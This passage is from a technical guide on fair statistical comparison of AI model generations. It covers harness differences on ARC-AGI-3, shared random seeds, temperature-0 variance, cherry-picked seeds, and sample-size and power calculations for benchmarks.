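An old score copied from a report is usually a single percentage without results for each task, so the evaluator can only do an unpaired test. The old run's settings may also differ from the new run's. Published scores can change too, so the measured difference between two models can depend on when someone copied the score. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that *Fortune* compared archived versions of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found changes to five metrics. The post gave Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, as 87.8%, then 78%, then 83%.

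The same launch shows how much a harness can affect scores. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which a model must work out the rules and goals for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026, Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, which gives every company's models the same minimal interface. With the Provider Adapter harness, which uses context features designed by the model's developer, its best score was 99.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored 7.8% with the Standard harness. The widely shared comparison was 99.9% against 7.8%, a gap of 92 points, but as TNW points out, the like-for-like gap, with both models on the Standard harness, is 55 points.

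The new model still wins easily, but the older model would also have scored higher with the other harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages when the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran Sol with its reasoning kept and long conversations summarised, and its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

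| Model and tasks | Standard harness | Reasoning kept and context summarised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, official leaderboard | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Even Sol's 38.3% and Astra's 99.9% can't be compared fairly, because they come from different games. The choice of games also affects the score, since Sol scored 7.8% on one set and 13.3% on the other with the official harness. An evaluator can't correct an old score by adding a fixed amount for the harness, because the gain varies. Changing the harness raised Sol's score by 25 points and Astra's by 37, and the gain would have to be smaller near 0% or 100%. A fair comparison would require running Sol on the semi-private games with the second harness.

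The models' reasoning effort also has to match. With the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, 54.8% at high and 62.7% at maximum. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% for that model, which was tested only at high effort because there was little time. The closest comparison is with Astra's 54.8%, although the two companies may not mean the same amount of reasoning by "high".

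There is some disagreement about which harness is fair. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended its standard approach as the fair way to compare models, while OpenAI recommends evaluations that use the settings of its own products. Both approaches are reasonable, but they measure different things. A company deciding whether to upgrade should run both generations in the harness it will deploy. If each generation will have its own harness, the evaluator can also compare them that way, but this compares whole systems, so any gain may come from the harness rather than the model.

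### When to rerun the older model

An evaluator can reasonably reuse the older model's results if they include the score of every trial on every task and nothing that could affect those scores has changed. Rerunning a few tasks is a sensible check, because hosted models and servers can change without notice. The evaluator should rerun the older model in full if the report gives only a total, or if the prompt, tools, token limit, time limit, reasoning effort or computing resources have changed. In the running example, this takes 240 runs, half the total.

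If a benchmark's maintainers fix only a task's grader, and the evaluator has saved the old model's answers, the evaluator can regrade them without rerunning the model. If the maintainers change a question or its files, both models must attempt the new version. Dropping the changed tasks from both sets of results also preserves the pairing, but the conclusion then covers fewer tasks.

When the older model is no longer available, the evaluator can run the new model in the old harness, if a copy exists, with the same limits. That comparison is valid for the old harness, but it could understate the improvement if the new model relies on features the harness lacks.

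Rerunning matters most when the evaluator selects tasks that the older model failed. Some of those failures were bad luck, so the same model would pass some of the tasks on another attempt. In the Opus 5 retest, the model missed nine flawed items on its first run and caught three of them on the second. If an evaluator had kept only those nine items and scored the first run as 0%, the same model would have appeared to improve by 33 percentage points. New runs of both models on the selected tasks remove this bias.

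### When both generations solve almost everything

When two models both pass nearly every task, there are few disagreements to test. If both pass the same 10 of 12 tasks, with one trial per task, the new model's best possible result is to pass the other two while the old one fails them, which gives p = 0.5.

Astra's results show how a ceiling on scores hides differences. Its scores at six levels of reasoning effort ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Maximum effort beat no reasoning by 27.5 points with the standard harness and by 1.9 with the Provider Adapter. The scoring rule creates part of the ceiling. The score for a level depends on how many actions the model takes compared with a human, and cannot exceed 1, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. With the Provider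 Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average, but a later model that halved that number again would gain almost nothing. The number of actions, cost or time could still distinguish the two models.

Tasks that are too hard cause the same problem. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the four leading models that The Decoder lists all scored between 0% and 0.37%, too close to zero to rank with any confidence.

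The best remedy is to add harder tasks. Removing easy ones saves money but does not make the comparison more sensitive. *When LLMs get significantly worse* shows that removing the tasks on which two models agree increases the average difference and the noise in the same proportion, so the difference is still the same number of standard errors. The savings can be large, as the paper cuts MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by almost half while keeping most of the questions on which results changed. The evaluator should use earlier data to choose which tasks to drop, spend the savings on harder tasks or more trials, and report the result as a difference on the reduced suite, since it will be larger than the difference on the original.

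## Choosing and sharing random seeds

When two models attempt the same tasks, most of the noise left in the comparison comes from differences between trials. Running more trials reduces that noise but takes more compute. An evaluator can remove some of the noise without extra compute by giving both models the same random seeds, though this works for only some kinds of seed.

### What each kind of seed is for

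| Seed | What it fixes | Question that varying it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The random numbers that pick each token | How much does this model's score change when it repeats the task? |
| Environment | The map, data, simulated user or puzzle that a program generates | How much does the score change on other versions from the same program? |
| Training | The model's starting weights, the order of its training data, or both | Would the same training method produce an equally good model again? |

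A company choosing between two released models needs only the first two. It will use those exact models, so it doesn't matter how they might have turned out with other training seeds. A researcher who claims that a new training method is better also needs several training seeds, because with one run of each method, they can't tell whether a difference comes from the method or from luck.

*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gave an early measurement of how much scores vary with the training seed. It compared ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in the seed for their starting weights. The standard deviation of their scores was 0.2 points on HellaSwag (10,042 sentence-completion questions), 1.1 on HumanEval and 2.2 on COPA, which has only 100 questions. On five of the 13 benchmarks, the standard deviation between seeds was larger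 than the standard error of a single model's score. On MATH, for example, it was 0.23 points against 0.14. The paper describes the variation between seeds as generally well below a single model's 95% confidence interval, but that interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score.

Fine-tuning can be less stable. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The three versions scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of training data or method that the researchers had measured. They had spent several weeks building new datasets to fix what they thought was a data problem.

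### Giving both models the same environments

Environment seeds matter when a program generates the tasks. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested eight models on 20 separately seeded sets of generated reasoning puzzles. It describes the scores as highly reproducible, and for five of the models the standard deviation across sets was less than 4% of the average score. But for a model that averages 80%, 4% of the average is 3.2 points. If two equally good models with that much variation attempted different sets, the gap between their scores would have a standard deviation of 4.5 points.

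Evaluators can reduce noise in a comparison by giving both models the same random seeds. Suppose each task in the running example takes place in a simulated shop with random stock and customers, and some versions of the shop are easier than others. The evaluator uses one environment seed for the first trial of both models, another for the second trial, and so on. An easy version then raises both models' scores, and its effect on the difference between them largely cancels out. Statisticians call this technique *common random numbers*.

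The gain depends on how much of the noise comes from the environment. Suppose it contributes 0.06 of each model's within-cell variance of 0.15, and token sampling contributes the other 0.09. If r is the correlation between the environment's effects on the two models, the covariance is 0.06r and the variance of the difference on one trial is

0.15 + 0.15 − 2 × 0.06r = 0.30 − 0.12r

With ten trials per cell in one condition, the standard errors are:

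| Environment seeds | Variance of one trial's difference | Standard error, these 12 tasks | Standard error, wider population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.30 | 5.0 points | 6.5 points |
| Shared, r = 0.5 | 0.24 | 4.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Shared, r = 1 | 0.18 | 3.9 points | 5.6 points |

In the best case, sharing seeds reduces trial noise as much as increasing the number of trials from ten to about 17. If one model tends to fail on the versions where the other succeeds, r is negative and sharing seeds makes the comparison noisier, but this is unlikely for two generations of the same model.

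The standard error for the 12 tasks alone has to account for the matching, so the evaluator calculates it from the variance of the seed-by-seed score differences. Adding the two within-cell variances would give 5.0 points whatever the value of r. The population standard error needs no adjustment, because the evaluator calculates it from the 12 task differences, which already include the benefit of matching.

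This gain can be lost without two precautions. Each trial needs a new environment seed, because ten trials in one version of the shop would measure performance only in that version. The simulator should also use a separate stream of random numbers for each part of the environment. If customers and tool failures draw on the same stream, one extra tool call by the new model shifts every later number, and the two models get different customers.

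### Why sharing a sampling seed rarely helps

A sampling seed fixes the list of random numbers that the software uses to pick tokens according to the model's probabilities. Two models have different probabilities, so the same number can pick different tokens. Once that happens, the models are continuing different texts, and later numbers no longer affect them in a similar way. Miller therefore treats the random parts of two models' scores as uncorrelated.

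Even repeated runs of the same model soon diverge. Bjarnason and colleagues found that when DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, was run repeatedly at temperature 0, the median point at which two runs first differed was the 56th token. Sharing a sampling seed does no harm in long tasks, but an evaluator shouldn't expect it to narrow the interval.

One-token answers are an exception, because the first random number decides the whole answer. A shared seed could then make two similar models' scores covary. If token probabilities are available, using the probability of the correct answer as the score is better. Miller recommends this because it removes the sampling noise.

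### Keeping seeds independent across tasks

Trial noise averages out across tasks only if the luck on one task is independent of the luck on the others. If the harness uses one environment seed for a whole run, all 12 tasks might share one simulated shop on the first trial, another on the second, and so on. An easy shop would then raise the score on every task.

Suppose each shop has the same effect on all 12 tasks. With independent seeds, trial noise gives one model's average a standard error of √(0.15/120), or 3.5 points. With the same ten seeds on every task, the standard error is √(0.06/10 + 0.09/120), or 8.2 points. Adding tasks barely reduces this error, because the first term depends only on the number of seeds. Even with unlimited tasks, it would be 7.7 points.

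Using the same seeds for both models removes this problem from the comparison only if both models respond to each shop in the same way. If r is 0.5, reusing ten seeds across tasks raises the standard error of the difference from 4.5 to 8.7 points.

The simplest solution is to compute each environment seed from the task's name and the trial number, and use it for both models. This gives each task its own seeds while keeping the models matched. Sampling seeds should also differ between tasks when answers are short. With one-token answers and a single seed, every answer would be sampled using the same random number, so an unlucky number could produce unlikely answers throughout the test.

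Tasks sometimes have to share an environment, for example when they all concern one simulated company. The evaluator can then treat runs with the same seed as a cluster and use clustered standard errors. These are unreliable with only ten clusters, so adding seeds is better than adding trials per seed. Training seeds always create dependence between scores, because one training run affects the model's performance on every task. When comparing training methods, the evaluator therefore has to use the number of training runs as the sample size, however many questions each model answers.

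### Why temperature 0 does not solve the problem

Even at temperature 0, rounding differences and slow or faulty tools can make repeated runs diverge, and no seed controls either.

Bjarnason and colleagues give an example from a task to modify Django, a web framework. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one continued with a plan to "search for the Paginator class" and the other with a plan to "check the Django source code". In the first run, the model searched only the file it assumed was the right one, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

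In their full experiment of 60,000 runs, published in February 2026, the standard deviation of the overall score was higher at temperature 0 than at the usual temperature for four of the six pairs of model and harness, and equal for the other two. Ten runs per setting are too few to show that temperature 0 increases the variation, but there is no sign of a reduction.

Temperature 0 can also change the result of a comparison. DeepSWE-preview is a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding. These were their average scores in the R2E-Gym harness:

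| Model | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.9% | 22.3% |
| Difference | +10.5 points | −3.1 points |

The extra training appears to help at the usual temperatures but to hurt at temperature 0. With ten runs per setting, both differences are well above trial noise. A third model, Devstral-2, scored about the same at both temperatures, so an evaluator can't correct for the effect with a fixed adjustment.

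Another reason Miller gives for not lowering the temperature to reduce noise is that doing so can bias the score. Suppose a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. At temperature 0 it always gives its more likely answer, so it gets three quarters of the questions right instead of two thirds. The between-task variance rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. With ten trials per question at the original temperature, the total variance per question would be 0.056, compared with 0.188 at temperature 0.

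Evaluators should therefore test a model at the temperature at which people will use it. If that temperature is 0, they should still run repeated trials.

### How many runs a fixed suite needs

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs of SWE-bench Verified each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement at the 0.05 level. The columns correspond to the smallest, median and largest standard deviations in their experiment.

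| True improvement | Standard deviation 0.7 points | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These numbers apply only to conclusions about the same 500 tasks. They also assume the evaluator already knows the standard deviation, so the smallest entries are optimistic. One run per agent gives no estimate of the noise in the total score, and two give a very poor one.

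Smaller tests are noisier. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested small reasoning models on AIME'24, the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition. Each problem is worth 3.3 points. Over ten seeds, a 1.5-billion-parameter model called R1-Distill averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The highest standard deviation for any model in the final results was 8.9 points. (The paper also mentions standard deviations of up to 15 points, but 15 is probably a range. Independent attempts at 30 pass-or-fail problems can't have a true standard deviation above √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points.)

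This noise can easily look like progress. The developers of Open-RS, three models made by further training R1-Distill, reported gains of 10 to 15 points on mathematics tests. In the ten-seed retest, the three models averaged between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME'24, not significantly better than R1-Distill. DeepScaleR, another model built on R1-Distill, reached 37.0% and also improved significantly on other tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for tests this small.

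They also ran the same models on five computer clusters with different hardware. AIME'24 averages differed by up to 8 points for an Open-RS model and 6 points for a 7-billion-parameter version of R1-Distill. Hardware may explain only part of these gaps. If the standard deviation between seeds is about 6 points and each average covers ten seeds, the highest and lowest of five averages would typically differ by 4 to 5 points even on identical machines. Running both models on the same hardware, or mixing their runs across the available machines, is still sensible.

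These results are from April 2025 and cover models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of how well current models do mathematics. But the limits of a 30-problem test still apply to any model that solves many of the problems only some of the time.

### How poorly a few seeds measure spread

Run counts depend on a standard deviation that the evaluator usually has to estimate, and a few seeds give a poor estimate. If scores are normally distributed between runs, s is the standard deviation measured from n seeds, and σ is the true one, then (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The 95% interval for σ is therefore

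s√((n − 1)/q₉₇.₅) to s√((n − 1)/q₂.₅)

where q₉₇.₅ and q₂.₅ are the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of that distribution.

| Seeds | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45s to 32s |
| 3 | 0.52s to 6.3s |
| 5 | 0.60s to 2.9s |
| 10 | 0.69s to 1.8s |
| 20 | 0.76s to 1.5s |

The three Greek models' scores had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so the interval for the true standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 28 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated from the 4.4 that they would need about 11 seeds per method to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power. If the true standard deviation were 2.3 points, they would need 3 seeds, and if it were 28, about 400. A standard deviation of 28 points is hard to believe, but three scores are too few to rule it out. They do show that a different seed can change the score by more than 7 points, which was enough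 to cast doubt on the earlier comparisons.

Ten seeds give a much better estimate of the standard deviation, but it is still imprecise. If ten runs of SWE-bench Verified gave a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the true value could plausibly be between 1.0 and 2.7. Detecting a 2-point improvement would take 9 runs if the true value were 1.5, but anywhere from 5 to 30 across that range.

An evaluator who has kept the score for every task can usually estimate the noise between trials more precisely. The evaluator calculates the variance between trials within each cell and averages it over the tasks, instead of taking the standard deviation of ten overall scores. In the running example, this gives 12 × 9 = 108 degrees of freedom for each model in each condition instead of 9. Three runs of a 500-task suite give 1,000 instead of 2. This works only if the trials are independent across tasks, so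 it doesn't help a study with three training seeds.

### Why spread across seeds is not a confidence interval

Some papers run a model with three seeds and report the average plus or minus the standard deviation, s. Readers may mistake this for a confidence interval, but s describes how much single runs vary. If the tasks are fixed, the standard error of the average over n seeds is s/√n. With three seeds, a 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors, or about 2.5s, on either side of the average. That interval leaves out the variation between tasks, which matters when the results are meant to apply to a wider population of tasks.

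Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) report uncertainty from both seeds and test items for *VANTAGE-Bench*, a test of how well models understand footage from fixed cameras. They ran Qwen3-VL-8B with three seeds at temperature 0, and separately calculated 95% intervals by resampling the test items.

| Task | Standard deviation across 3 seeds | 95% interval from resampling items |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether an event happened | 0.31 | ±7.64 |
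| Answering questions about a video | 0.09 | ±2.68 |
| Pointing to a location | 0.42 | ±2.94 |
| Describing a video's events | 0.32 | ±2.26 |
| Tracking an object | 0.40 | ±2.90 |

The first task has only 163 items, and the margin of error for a single model is nearly 8 points. A reader who used the spread between seeds as the margin might wrongly treat a 2-point lead as decisive. Bhat and colleagues warn that this spread is not a confidence interval and shouldn't be used to judge whether two models differ. Separate confidence intervals for the two models would be better, and an interval for their paired difference would be better still.

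### Fixing seeds before the first run

Choosing seeds after seeing the results biases the comparison. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above. For R1-Distill on AIME'24, reporting the best of ten seeds would raise its score about 7 points above the mean.

The bias would be even larger in the running example. In one condition, a single pass through the 12 tasks has a standard deviation of √(0.15/12), or 11.2 points. An evaluator who compared the new model's best pass out of ten with the old model's average would find a lead of about 17 points, on average, even if the models were equally good. Comparing the two models' best passes is also unfair, because it favours the model whose scores vary more.

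Less obvious choices have a similar effect. An evaluator might drop a run that looks odd, replace an environment in which the new model got stuck, or repeat only the disappointing runs. Each decision may seem reasonable on its own, but these decisions favor the new model if the evaluator scrutinizes its unlucky runs more than the old model's.

To prevent this, the evaluator should write down the seeds, or the rule that generates them, before the first run and report every planned trial. Any list of seeds will do, such as 1 to 10. The plan should also say which failures justify a rerun. A server crash unrelated to the model might qualify, but a time-out caused by the model's slow progress should count as a failure. The same rule must apply to both models, and a rerun should use the original seed.

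The log for each trial should include the sampling and environment seeds, model version, temperature, software versions and hardware. It should also include the full output, because using the same seed again may not reproduce the run.

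## Calculating how many tasks and trials are needed

A plan that lists the seeds should also include the number of tasks and trials. The evaluator can calculate both from the size of the difference that matters and the amount of noise. Sometimes the calculation shows that a suite is too small to detect that difference reliably, and the evaluator can learn this before paying for the runs.

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) gave an early warning that language researchers were skipping this calculation. They estimated that on MRPC, a test with 1,725 questions, a new model would have to beat the best existing one by 1.6 points to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Papers that claimed a record on MRPC reported an average gain of only 0.6 points.

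Significant results from small tests also tend to exaggerate the true difference. In an example from Card and colleagues, 65% of all people prefer system B to system A, and a survey of 25 people has only about a 30% chance of a significant result. A result in B's favour is significant only if at least 18 of the 25 (72%) prefer B, so every such result overstates the true preference of 65%.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examined benchmarks on which a language model grades each answer from 0 to 5. The minimum detectable differences on these benchmarks ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points. The median of 60 published improvements was 0.28 points, which is below that entire range.

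### Choosing the inputs

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose δ, the smallest difference that would change the decision.
2. Choose the false-positive rate, usually 5%, and the power, usually 80%.
3. Estimate the between-task and within-cell variances from a pilot, which is a small trial version of the evaluation.
4. Solve for the number of tasks or trials. If both are already fixed, solve for the minimum detectable difference and decide whether the evaluation is worth running.

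*How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) recommends setting δ to the smallest improvement that would justify preferring one system, given the cost of evaluation and the risks of using that system. For example, a company that would have to rewrite its software to switch models might set δ to 5 points because it would ignore any smaller gain. δ should not be based on the difference in the pilot, which is mostly noise.

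A significant result normally shows only that the difference is not zero. If the company must be confident that the gain exceeds 5 points, and it expects a true gain of 12, δ is 7 points. Planning for a difference of 12 would make the test far too small.

Lower error rates require more runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified, with a typical amount of noise, takes 9 runs per agent at the usual false-positive rate and power. It takes 14 if the false-positive rate is 1%, or 15 if the power is 95%.

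The pilot needs at least two trials per cell so that the evaluator can subtract the trial noise from the variance of the task differences. Without this subtraction, the formula counts trial noise twice. If the tasks come in related groups, Miller recommends drawing whole groups for the pilot so that the variances reflect the correlation within each group.

### The sample-size formula

Miller's formula gives the number of independent tasks for a paired comparison:

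n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance across tasks in the true difference between the models, and it equals 0.02 in the running example. σ_A² and σ_B² are the mean within-cell variances of models A and B, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of trials per task. The normal distribution gives z_α/2 = 1.96 for a 5% false-positive rate and z_β = 0.84 for 80% power.

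The middle factor, divided by n, is the square of the standard error. A measured difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured one would fall short about half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives the formula. Because δ is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many tasks.

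(Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, describes Miller's formula as unpaired. That is a mistake, because ω² already subtracts the covariance between the models.)

Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions (7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03²) when ω² is 1/9 and there is no trial noise, and concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions. The 1/9 comes from the arithmetic slip in Miller's pairing example. With the correct value, 1/12, the answer is 727.

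Leaving out trial noise changes the required number of questions much more. If scores are pass or fail, with one trial per question and a within-cell variance of 1/6 for each model, detecting the same 3-point difference requires about 3,630 questions. A benchmark of 1,000 questions is therefore enough only if the evaluator averages many trials or scores answers by their probabilities.

Rearranging the formula gives the minimum detectable difference for a suite of fixed size:

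δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) × √((ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n)

Miller applies this to 198 questions with ω² = 1/9 and within-cell variances of 1/6. Increasing the number of trials from 1 to 10 reduces the detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (Recalculating gives 13.3 and 7.6, or 12.9 and 6.8 with the corrected ω².)

### What 12 tasks can detect

For one condition of the running example, the formula gives 2.80 × √((0.02 + 0.30/K)/12). An evaluator who cares only about these 12 tasks drops the 0.02.

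| Trials per cell | Wider population | Wider population, t distribution | These 12 tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 points | 50 points | 44 points |
| 5 | 23 | 25 | 20 |
| 10 | 18 | 20 | 14 |
| Unlimited | 11 | 13 | 0 |

The t distribution gives larger figures because the evaluator estimates the standard error from only 12 differences. An estimate that is too small would produce false positives, so the threshold for significance rises from 1.96 standard errors to 2.20. For 80% power, the true difference has to be about 3.08 standard errors instead of 2.80. With ten trials, the standard error is 6.5 points, so the true difference has to be 3.08 × 6.5, or about 20 points.

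This correction shrinks quickly as the sample grows. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) measured changes in ARC-AGI-3 scores over 27 separate series of harness revisions. The minimum detectable change was 6.4 points with the normal approximation and 6.7 with the t distribution.

The planned 240 runs per condition can therefore detect a large improvement between generations, but not a modest one. If a 10-point gain would change the decision, the evaluator cannot run enough trials on these 12 tasks to draw a conclusion about the wider population of tasks. With ten trials per cell, the evaluator would need 40 tasks by the formula, or about 42 with the t distribution. Whether to add tasks or trials also depends on what each costs.

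### The minimum detectable difference is not the significance threshold

With ten trials per cell in the running example, a measured lead of about 14 points is enough for significance, but the minimum detectable difference, which refers to the unknown true difference, is 20 points. If the true lead were 14 points, the test would detect it only about half the time. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) also warns against confusing the significance threshold with the minimum detectable difference.

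*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) treats the smallest result that could be significant as the minimum detectable effect. It compares AI agents with and without a controller on 60 tasks per benchmark. For a significant difference, the result must change on at least six tasks, all in the same direction. Six out of 60 is 10%, so the paper gives 10 points as the minimum detectable effect. But if the controller truly fixed 10% of tasks and broke none, it would fix at least six of the 60 only 56% of the time. For 80% power, it would have to fix about 13%. The paper's other calculations do use power, and they show that a true 5-point improvement would be significant 7.9% of the time and that detecting it reliably would take 157 tasks.

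By the same reasoning, a test that gives a p-value of about 0.05 had only half the questions needed to detect a difference of the observed size with 80% power. Kotawala's example is a 0.46-point gap between two small models on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, with p = 0.049. A repeat on new questions could easily miss a true gap of that size, even though the p-value is correct.

### Two models in a single cell

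Sometimes an evaluator cares about one task under one condition, such as whether a model can complete a particular workflow. There is then no between-task variance, and the sample size is the number of trials. If model A passes half the time, these are the numbers of trials per model that give 80% power:

| Model B's success rate | Trials per model | Approximate number for an exact test |
|---|---|---|
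| 60% | 388 | 408 |
| 70% | 93 | 103 |
| 80% | 39 | 45 |
| 90% | 20 | 25 |

The middle column uses a common refinement of the formula for two success rates. It calculates the significance threshold from the variance the scores would have if both models had the average of the two success rates. Miller's simpler version gives slightly smaller numbers, from 385 down to 17.

Exact tests need more trials because pass counts are whole numbers, so the p-value moves in jumps. For example, the sign test on 12 tasks has no possible p-value between 0.039 and 0.146, so its actual false-positive rate is 3.9% instead of 5%. This stricter threshold makes real differences harder to detect. Fisher's exact test has the same problem when there are few trials, and the right-hand column uses a standard continuity correction to account for it.

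With ten trials per model and a within-cell variance of 0.15, the minimum detectable difference on a single task is about 49 points. The running example therefore provides little information about how the models compare on most individual tasks.

### Planning without a pilot

Wang offers a shortcut for evaluators who have no pilot data, based on the finding that a paired difference with one trial per task is usually about as noisy as one model's score:

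SE(A − B) ≈ √(p(1 − p)/n)

The evaluator needs only a rough guess at the accuracy p. For two models that score about 70% on a 500-task suite, the standard error is about 2.0 points and the minimum detectable difference is 5.7 points. Detecting a 3-point difference at 50% accuracy would take about 2,180 tasks. On HumanEval's 164 problems, the minimum detectable difference at 50% accuracy is 11 points. Wang's figure of 8 points for a paired test with one trial is the threshold for significance, not the minimum detectable difference.

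The shortcut combines both kinds of noise, so it can't be used to estimate how much extra trials would help. That requires separate estimates of the two, which Wang has published for many benchmarks. The shortcut also gives too few tasks for models that are close to guessing on multiple-choice questions, which could need twice as many. Even in the running example, the single-trial difference has a variance of 0.32, which is more than the shortcut allows because p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25.

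Another option is to guess how often the models will disagree. With one pass-or-fail trial per task, the variance of the paired difference is the disagreement rate minus δ², and δ² is usually small enough to ignore. With 100 questions, the minimum detectable difference is about 9 points if the models disagree on 10% of them and about 12.5 points if they disagree on 20%. For tests of compressed models, *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) recommends setting a cautiously high disagreement rate before any pilot.

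Earlier results can make this guess more accurate. Card and colleagues found that disagreement rates on the practice questions of the reading test SQuAD 2.0 predicted those on its final test with a correlation of 0.99. This works only if both sets of questions come from the same source and nobody has trained a model on the practice set.

A common mistake is to adjust an unpaired calculation for pairing without checking what the original formula calculates. In Kotawala's example, two models with accuracies of 65% and 60%, whose scores have a correlation of 0.30, need 1,028 shared questions. A formula that includes the variance of only one model gives 736, and multiplying by 1 − 0.30 to allow for pairing reduces this to 515, about half the correct number. Putting 515 back into the formula for the minimum detectable difference would show that it is too few.

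### When the pilot variance is uncertain

The number of tasks needed is proportional to the variance, which a small pilot estimates only roughly. If the running example were a pilot, its estimate of 0.05 for the variance of the task differences would come from only 12 values. Assuming the differences are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true variance runs from 0.025 to 0.144. The estimate of 40 tasks to detect a 10-point difference is therefore uncertain, and the number actually needed could be between 20 and 114.

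A cautious evaluator can plan with a higher variance of 0.079, since there is 80% confidence that the true value is lower. This would require 62 tasks, about 50% more, but it reduces the risk of too little power.

The split between trial noise and between-task variance is even less certain. Subtracting the trial noise of 0.030 from both ends of the interval gives a between-task variance between zero and 0.114. With 12 tasks, enough trials could detect almost any difference if that variance is zero, but even unlimited trials could not reliably detect a difference below 27 points if it is 0.114.

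*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* has the same problem. If each score has a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, unlimited repeats would reduce the minimum detectable change only from 6.7 to 5.9 points. If the standard deviation is 8 points, they would reduce it to 2.1 points.

### Checking the plan by simulation

The formulas work best with many independent tasks and a test based on the average difference. Simulation can handle small suites, related tasks and other tests. The method that Card and colleagues recommend has three steps:

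1. Write a program that generates scores with the assumed true difference, variances and groups of tasks.
2. Generate one complete set of results and analyse it with the test planned for the real data.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. The power is the share of repeats in which the result is significant and favours the better model.

With 10,000 repeats, an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. Running the same program with the true difference set to zero estimates the false-positive rate. Since the inputs are guesses, Card and colleagues recommend trying a range of values.

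The formula can overstate power considerably. In the running example with one trial per cell, the formula gives 80% power for a true lead of 46 points. With a variance of 0.32, that lead means the new model alone passes about 49% of tasks and the old model alone about 4%. Because there are only 12 tasks, we can calculate the probability of every outcome exactly instead of approximating it by simulation. The lead would be significant under McNemar's exact test only about 45% of the time.

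If each cell has ten trials and the task differences are normally distributed, a test based on their average has 80% power to detect a 20-point lead, but the sign test has only about 61%.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a free Python library that calculates power by formula or simulation. The formula is for unpaired scores, so it usually overstates the number of tasks needed for a paired comparison. The simulation can include difficulty that both models share, but Chandrahas calls this setting simplified and its results indicative. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) explain similar calculations for training seeds in *How Many Random Seeds?* and warn that the error rates can be wrong when the data violate a test's assumptions.

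An evaluator with results from earlier models can resample real tasks instead of making up scores. Kotawala did this for three pairs of models on a public leaderboard, drawing 1,000 samples of the size the formula gave for each pair. The power was within 3 points of the intended 80%. It was lower with 20% fewer questions and higher with 20% more, as the formula predicts.

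## Splitting a fixed compute budget between tasks and repeats

The sample-size formula takes the number of trials as given and returns the number of tasks. An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose both. In one condition of the running example, each model gets 120 runs, which could be ten trials on each of 12 tasks or one trial on each of 120. If the evaluator uses n tasks, the variance of the average difference between the models is

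0.02/n + 0.30/120

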